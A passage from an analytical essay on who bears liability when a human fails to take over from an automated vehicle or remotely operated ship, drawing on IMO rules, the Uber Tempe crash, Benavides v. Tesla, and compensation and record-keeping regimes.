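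The argument is based on a reading of the code and the law of the sea. It does not measure how often masters lack what they need, or set a minimum number of seconds or picture quality. Its practical value is in what Leite Neves da Luz wants governments to test during the coming trial period: handovers between centres, weak connections, alerts from several ships at once, software updates that change who does what, and overrides attempted under time pressure. Near misses and failed interventions may be more informative than a count of voyages without accidents.

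The gap also matters legally. The Convention on the Law of the Sea requires each state to exercise effective control over ships flying its flag and to ensure that a properly qualified master is in charge of each one. A state that approved a remote master who could not in practice control the ship might formally meet the second requirement but fail the first.

### The case for one named master

Naming one master may misrepresent who controls a vessel if control is spread among software, operators, a company and a satellite provider. An alternative is to make the company responsible for the whole system, as Britain plans to do with licensed operators of cars that have no user-in-charge.

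Keeping a master has practical advantages. The crew of a nearby ship calling by radio need an answer from someone who can order a turn, and a coastguard officer organising a rescue needs to deal with someone in command of the vessel, not its software supplier. Inside the centre, having a single master reduces the risk that two people each assume the other has taken over. A named master also has a reason to ask difficult questions before departure and the authority to cancel the voyage if the answers are poor. The master already has the duty to help people in distress, so abolishing the role would mean assigning that duty to someone else.

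IMO allows several people to serve as master in turn during a voyage. An 18-hour survey on eight-hour shifts would have three masters, and at each handover the new master may be responsible for a situation they have only just begun to understand. The outgoing master should therefore not leave during an avoidance turn.

The strongest argument against holding a single master responsible is that everyone else may be satisfied with having a name. Once a company has someone to put on the form, it has less reason to ask whether that person could have stopped the boat. The company should therefore have its own duty to provide the staff, the communications link and the tested software, while the master should have to use them properly and refuse to operate without them. If a master accepts a sixth boat against their own judgement, both the master and the company that asked have failed in their duties.

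## Assigning liability after a failed takeover

After a collision, the person who was supposed to take over is the easiest to find and to blame. An investigator who begins with that person's mistakes may never reach the earlier decisions that left them without enough time, information or control. It is better to begin with the machine and ask, in this order:

1. Was the machine within its limits?
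2. Did it issue a takeover request?
3. Was there enough time to respond?
4. Could this particular person have acted?
5. Would acting have prevented the harm?
6. Who created the conditions?

The order matters because answering an early question can settle a later one. If the machine issued no request and the supervisor had no duty to watch, the supervisor is not at fault for responding slowly. The answers explain what happened, but they do not determine who pays or who goes to court, because criminal courts, civil juries and insurers can treat the same facts differently.

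### A collision on line 20

Suppose one operator ashore supervises the example survey boat and a second boat. The survey boat is following line 20 at 4 knots when its radar detects a motor yacht 1 nautical mile ahead, coming straight towards it at 20 knots. The boat must begin to turn by the time the two vessels are 0.3 nautical miles apart, which leaves 105 seconds. The software takes 30 seconds to confirm the yacht's course and the link takes 4 seconds, so the operator has 71 seconds.

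When the alert sounds, the operator is steering the second boat by hand around a fishing vessel. Eight seconds later the operator presses "acknowledge" to silence the alarm. Until a software update the previous week, that button only muted the sound. Now it also signals that a person has taken over, so the boat that sent the alert cancels its planned turn and waits for a command. The operator returns to it after 85 seconds, too late to prevent a collision with the yacht, and one of the yacht's passengers breaks an arm.

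The boat was operating within its limits. The sea was calm, the radar worked, and the owner's approved plan allowed one operator for two boats. The boat also issued an accurate takeover request. The request left enough time if a seated operator needs at most a minute to take over, as the owner had assumed, but that figure came from trials with one boat.

If the second boat was in open water, this operator could have stopped it and switched to the first. But if releasing control of the second boat would have sent it into the fishing vessel, the operator could not have protected both boats.

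Turning the boat within 71 seconds would have prevented the collision, as would doing nothing, because the boat would then have turned by itself. The apparent carelessness with the alarm was a habit that had been harmless a week earlier.

The supplier changed what a button did, and the owner installed the update without telling the operators, although the IMO wants remote operators "actively involved" in validating a system in realistic conditions. The owner also gave one person two boats and could have foreseen that both would sometimes need help at once. Nobody on the yacht was looking ahead, and the collision regulations require both vessels to turn right when two power-driven vessels meet head-on. A fair division would put most of the blame on the owner and the supplier, some on the yacht's skipper, and little on the operator.

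### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own experimental driving system. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

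| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 seconds | Driving itself at about 44 mph | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 seconds | Radar detected the pedestrian but classified her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 seconds | Changed the classification repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle", and predicted no collision | Looking down |
| 1.5 seconds | Placed her partly in its lane and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
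| 1.2 seconds | Found that it could no longer steer around her, and held back its brakes for one second | Looked up at about this time |
| 0.2 seconds | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | Stopped driving itself | Turned the wheel |
| Impact | Travelling at 39 mph | Braked 0.7 seconds later |

The car was within the limits Uber had set, which allowed night driving on mapped city roads at up to 45 mph. But those limits did not account for a weakness in the software, whose designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

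The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The fastest person in the British simulator study needed 0.70 seconds to take over, so nobody could have responded in time. If the operator's only duty had been to answer requests, she would have had no chance to perform it.

Her job, however, was to watch the road the whole time. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. The street lighting was adequate and nothing blocked the view. Video shows that while the car was moving, the operator spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone, which was streaming a television show. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records showed that she had not.

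### Uber's choices

Uber added the one-second delay before braking to keep the car from braking hard for hazards that did not exist, and it relied on the operator to respond to real ones. Yet the car did not alert her when the delay began. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision after that second, the system would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Uber also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving. The two sets of radar used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The Volvo system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

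About five months before the crash, Uber reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which let it run more cars. The remaining operator had to watch the road and also record unusual events on a tablet. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video, even though the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine.

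The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, along with Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's light regulation. The NTSB does not assign blame or legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages.

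Only the operator faced criminal charges. In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. A judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash.

### Benavides v. Tesla

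On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to the electric vehicle news site Electrek, the car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Tahoe. She died, and he was severely injured.

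In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) called the result a warning that blaming the driver might no longer persuade juries.

The division of fault limited Tesla's share of the compensation to a third of about $129 million, because Florida law generally makes each party pay only its own share. McGee had settled separately. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives Tesla's share as $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, or $42.6 million in all. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, against Tesla alone, so Tesla owed far more than McGee despite its smaller share of the fault.

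The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three features: a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. They also argued that Tesla had not warned drivers adequately. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which the business federation and three other trade groups filed in support of Tesla's appeal, makes the main opposing arguments. It notes that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. It argues that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that braking for objects beside the road might cause cars to stop unnecessarily and be hit from behind.

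The objection about braking has some force. The one about driver monitoring is weaker, because General Motors had been selling a car since 2017 that used a camera to check the driver's attention and limited hands-free driving to mapped motorways. The NTSB had also urged six manufacturers of Level 2 cars in 2017 to detect inattentive drivers more effectively. One of the two tests in Florida law is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the risk of a driver looking away from the road is highly foreseeable. It is less clear whether a camera would have helped this driver, who had his foot on the accelerator.

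Tesla (2025) asked the trial judge to set the verdict aside, arguing that McGee was the sole cause of the crash. Failing that, it argued that Florida law caps punitive damages at three times the compensation awarded against it, or about $128 million, and that the Constitution limits them to the amount of that compensation. The judge refused in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), lists the appeal as pending in its latest update, from July 2026, so the verdict could still be overturned or reduced.

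### What carries over to Level 3

Neither car had a Level 3 system. Autopilot was Level 2, so McGee had to watch the road throughout. Uber was aiming for Level 4, but its system was experimental and depended on an operator who watched constantly. McGee and the Uber operator were therefore both at fault for looking away, which a driver using a Level 3 system is allowed to do.

The same conduct could lead to a different result in a Level 3 car. If the Tempe operator had been watching a film on a screen that the manufacturer allowed her to use, an alert 0.2 seconds before impact would have been the system's failure. In Britain, she would also have been protected from driving offences as a user-in-charge. Most cases would then depend on the answers to the investigator's third and fourth questions, about time and the individual's ability to respond, because looking away would no longer be a fault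 in itself.

The principle that a company can share responsibility for how people predictably behave around its machine still applies. The Benavides jury held Tesla partly liable even though the driver had a continuous duty to watch. The argument should be stronger against a manufacturer that tells drivers they may stop watching and then gives them too little time to take over. But one jury verdict under Florida law does not bind other courts, and an appeal court may overturn it.

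Both crashes also happened on roads, with the supervisor in the vehicle, so they are weak evidence of how a court would judge a pilot on shore who saw the scene through a delayed video link.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that people often hold a human operator responsible for the failure of an automated system over which the operator had little control. Elish calls this operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 loss of Air France Flight 447. Early accounts of both stressed human error and gave less weight to confusing displays and automation.

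The survey boat's operator would fit her description well. The report "operator acknowledged the alarm and failed to act" would be accurate but would omit the changed button, the untested update and the second boat.

The Tempe crash partly fits Elish's claim. The operator was the only person charged with a crime, while the company that removed her colleague, disabled the emergency braking and seldom checked its cameras faced no charges. She had no say in those decisions. But Elish's claim concerns people with little control, and this operator had a wheel, a brake pedal, a clear view and at least two seconds to act.

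One objection to Elish is that supervisors can be truly negligent, and calling them crumple zones may excuse them. A company can provide a good alert, ample time and reasonable working hours, and the supervisor can still ignore the job. The Tempe operator's phone began streaming the show at 9.16 pm, more than 40 minutes before the crash. That was a decision, unlike the gradual loss of attention that vigilance research would predict in almost anyone. The NTSB is not entirely consistent on this point. It calls a 26.5-second look away from the road earlier in the trip a clear example of deliberate distraction, but also describes her prolonged distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency".

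Both descriptions can be true. Someone who has completed the same route 73 times without disaster is more likely to think it is safe to watch a television show, and a company that knows this has a duty to check on its operators. Neither party's negligence cancels the other's. The better conclusion is therefore that the operator deserved some blame, but the criminal law assigned her too much.

Benavides is poor evidence for Elish's theory of the moral crumple zone. The jury assigned most of the fault to the driver, but it also faulted the car's design and ordered the manufacturer to pay more than $240 million. Civil claimants tend to sue companies because companies can pay, which gives claimants a reason to look for defects. Criminal negligence is easier to prove against one person who was using a phone than against an organisation in which many people made the decisions. Employees in criminal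 cases may therefore be most at risk of becoming moral crumple zones.

At sea, the master whom IMO's code always holds responsible runs the same risk.

### Four routes to compensation

An injured person needs money long before lawyers have resolved the six questions. The routes to compensation differ in who pays first and what the injured person has to prove.

| Route | Who pays first | What the injured person must show | Main gap |
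|---|---|---|---|
| British insurance scheme | The car's insurer | That a car driving itself caused the accident | Covers only vehicles the government recognises as self-driving |
| New EU product liability rules | The manufacturer, including a software maker | A defect, the harm and a link between them | Does not cover products already on the market |
| Manufacturer's promise | The manufacturer | Whatever the promise requires | May not cover a missed takeover |
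| Shipowner liability | The owner, usually through an insurer | Usually that somebody on the owner's side was at fault | A cap on the total |

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays the injured person and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The injured person does not have to analyse the software. The Act also covers the person in the driving seat, who could not claim under ordinary motor insurance for injuries they had caused themselves.

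This scheme is harder to apply after a failed takeover. If the driver takes control a second before the collision, the car is no longer driving itself on impact. The Act includes accidents that the self-driving car only partly caused, which should cover many such cases. However, the driver's compensation may be reduced if they were partly to blame, and they get nothing if the accident was wholly due to their own negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. Insurers may also exclude some claims by owners who altered the software or failed to install updates they knew were critical for safety.

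The EU's new product liability directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules still apply to older products. The new directive explicitly treats software as a product and can make a manufacturer liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety. Claimants do not have to prove negligence. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It may also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if this is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

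Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability to an injured person does not shrink because someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If the survey boat's new button was a defect, the yacht's passenger could claim in full from the software supplier even if the operator had also been careless, whereas Tesla could reduce the claim against it by pointing to McGee's fault. But the directive does not protect companies or cover property used only for professional purposes, so the boat's owner would have to rely on its contract with the supplier.

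Manufacturers' public statements accepting liability may not settle who is liable after a failed takeover. Volvo said in 2015 that it would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Mercedes-Benz made similar comments in 2022 about Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system for motorway traffic. These statements suggest the companies are confident in their systems, but an injured person cannot necessarily enforce a remark made to journalists. The statements also tend to assume that drivers respond when the system asks them to. A manufacturer could keep its promise and still argue that a driver who ignored a ten-second takeover request was responsible for what followed. It also cannot take on a driver's criminal liability.

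### When the owner of a boat has to pay

Claims between colliding vessels usually depend on fault. Under a 1910 convention that many countries apply, each owner pays in proportion to their vessel's share of the fault. If a court puts 70 per cent of the fault on a survey boat and 30 per cent on a yacht that needs £100,000 of repairs, the yacht's owner recovers £70,000. An injured passenger can claim the full amount from either owner, who can then recover the other's share.

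If nobody was at fault, or the cause remains unclear, each side bears its own loss. An autonomous boat makes this outcome more likely. A hidden software error could cause a collision even though the owner had bought a certified system, tested it and staffed it properly. The yacht's owner would then have no claim against the boat's owner and would have to seek compensation from the software supplier.

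Shipowners can also cap their liability under the main international convention. For a ship of up to 2,000 gross tonnage, the cap for one incident is roughly $4 million for deaths and injuries and $2 million for other claims. Countries may set different limits for ships under 300 tons, such as the survey boat. A claim for a broken arm would fall well below the cap, but claims from a collision that sank a ferry might exceed it.

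Owners lose the cap on their liability only if they personally intended the loss, or acted recklessly, knowing it would probably happen. An operator's mistake does not remove the cap. A director who knew the collision-avoidance system had failed its last test and sent the boat into a crowded harbour anyway might come close to meeting this standard. Uber's choices in Tempe were careless but would probably fall short of it, because the company relied on its operators to prevent the harm.

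### Remote operators and software suppliers

An employer normally pays for its employees' negligence at work, so a remote operator on the owner's staff is unlikely to have to pay ruinous damages personally. The position is less clear if a separate company runs the remote operations centre. IMO provides for such companies and lets them have their own safety management system, but its code does not divide liability between them and the owner. The convention that caps liability protects owners, charterers, managers and operators of ships, as well as people for whose mistakes the owner is responsible. A company that only supplies pilots by the hour might be a manager, an operator or neither.

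A software supplier may have no cap on its liability if the owner is not legally responsible for the supplier's mistakes. After a serious accident, people who could recover only part of their losses from the owner would then sue the supplier for the rest. Suppliers can limit their liability to the owner by contract, but not their liability to third parties, such as passengers on a passing yacht. The IMO says that software should be traceable to the organisations that develop, supply and operate it. This helps claimants find the right company, but does not determine what it owes them.

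It is also unclear which countries can prosecute a remote pilot. After a collision on the high seas, the Convention on the Law of the Sea allows only the ship's flag state, or the person's own country, to prosecute "the master or any other person in the service of the ship". A remote pilot employed by a contractor in a third country may not count as being in the service of the ship. That country might then claim the right to prosecute because the pilot made the mistake on its territory.

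Until courts or legislators settle these points, owners can address some of them in contracts. Those contracts should specify who tests each update, who tells the operators about it, and who pays if either step is missed.

### Records of who had control

The argument about the Tempe operator depended heavily on records. The car's log showed what the software had detected, the inward-facing camera showed where she was looking, and the streaming service's data showed what was on her phone. Together they disproved her account, but they also revealed the braking delay and the late alert, so an operator with a good defence needs such records as much as a prosecutor does.

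IMO asks for records detailed enough to reconstruct a ship's operation completely, including remote operation and automated decisions. A remote centre should keep its data in tamper-proof storage. Only one location should be able to control a ship at a time, and the ship and the centre should both clearly show which one it is. These provisions would establish where the ship was being controlled from, but not necessarily whether the person there knew they had control. For the collision on line 20, the log would have to show that the boat treated "acknowledge" as a takeover, and an investigator would also need a copy of the screen to see whether the operator could have known.

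A useful record of a takeover would contain:

- when the boat sent the alert, and when it appeared on the operator's screen
- what the operator could see at that moment, including the delay in the video
- every command, and who or what controlled the rudder and engine
- the software version and the date of the last update
- what the operator's other boats were doing

The clocks also have to agree. If the boat's clock and the centre's are five seconds apart and the operator has only eight seconds to act, as in the speedboat example, nobody can tell whether a command came in time. The one-second accuracy that UN Regulation 157 requires is enough to show that a driver ignored a ten-second request, but it would not be enough for a case like Tempe, in which the alert, the operator's steering and the impact all fell within a fifth of a second.

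IMO's minimum storage period of 30 days suits an official investigation that begins at once, since the authorities can ask for the data, but it works poorly for private claimants, who may sue much later. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, the Benavides suit began on 22 April 2021, three days short of two years after the crash. Claims over collisions at sea also commonly have a two-year time limit. An owner that kept data only for the minimum period could lawfully delete the log of a near miss, or of a collision it had not noticed, long before anyone asked for it.

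Who holds the data matters as much as how long it is kept. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data from the Key Largo crash, and that an expert for the plaintiffs then recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla argued after the trial that the judge should not have let the jury hear evidence about how it handled the data. Whatever the appeal court decides, an injured person should not need a forensic expert to learn whether the machine issued a takeover request. Owners should keep the full record for at least two years after any collision, failed takeover or near miss, and give a copy to someone with no stake in the claim.
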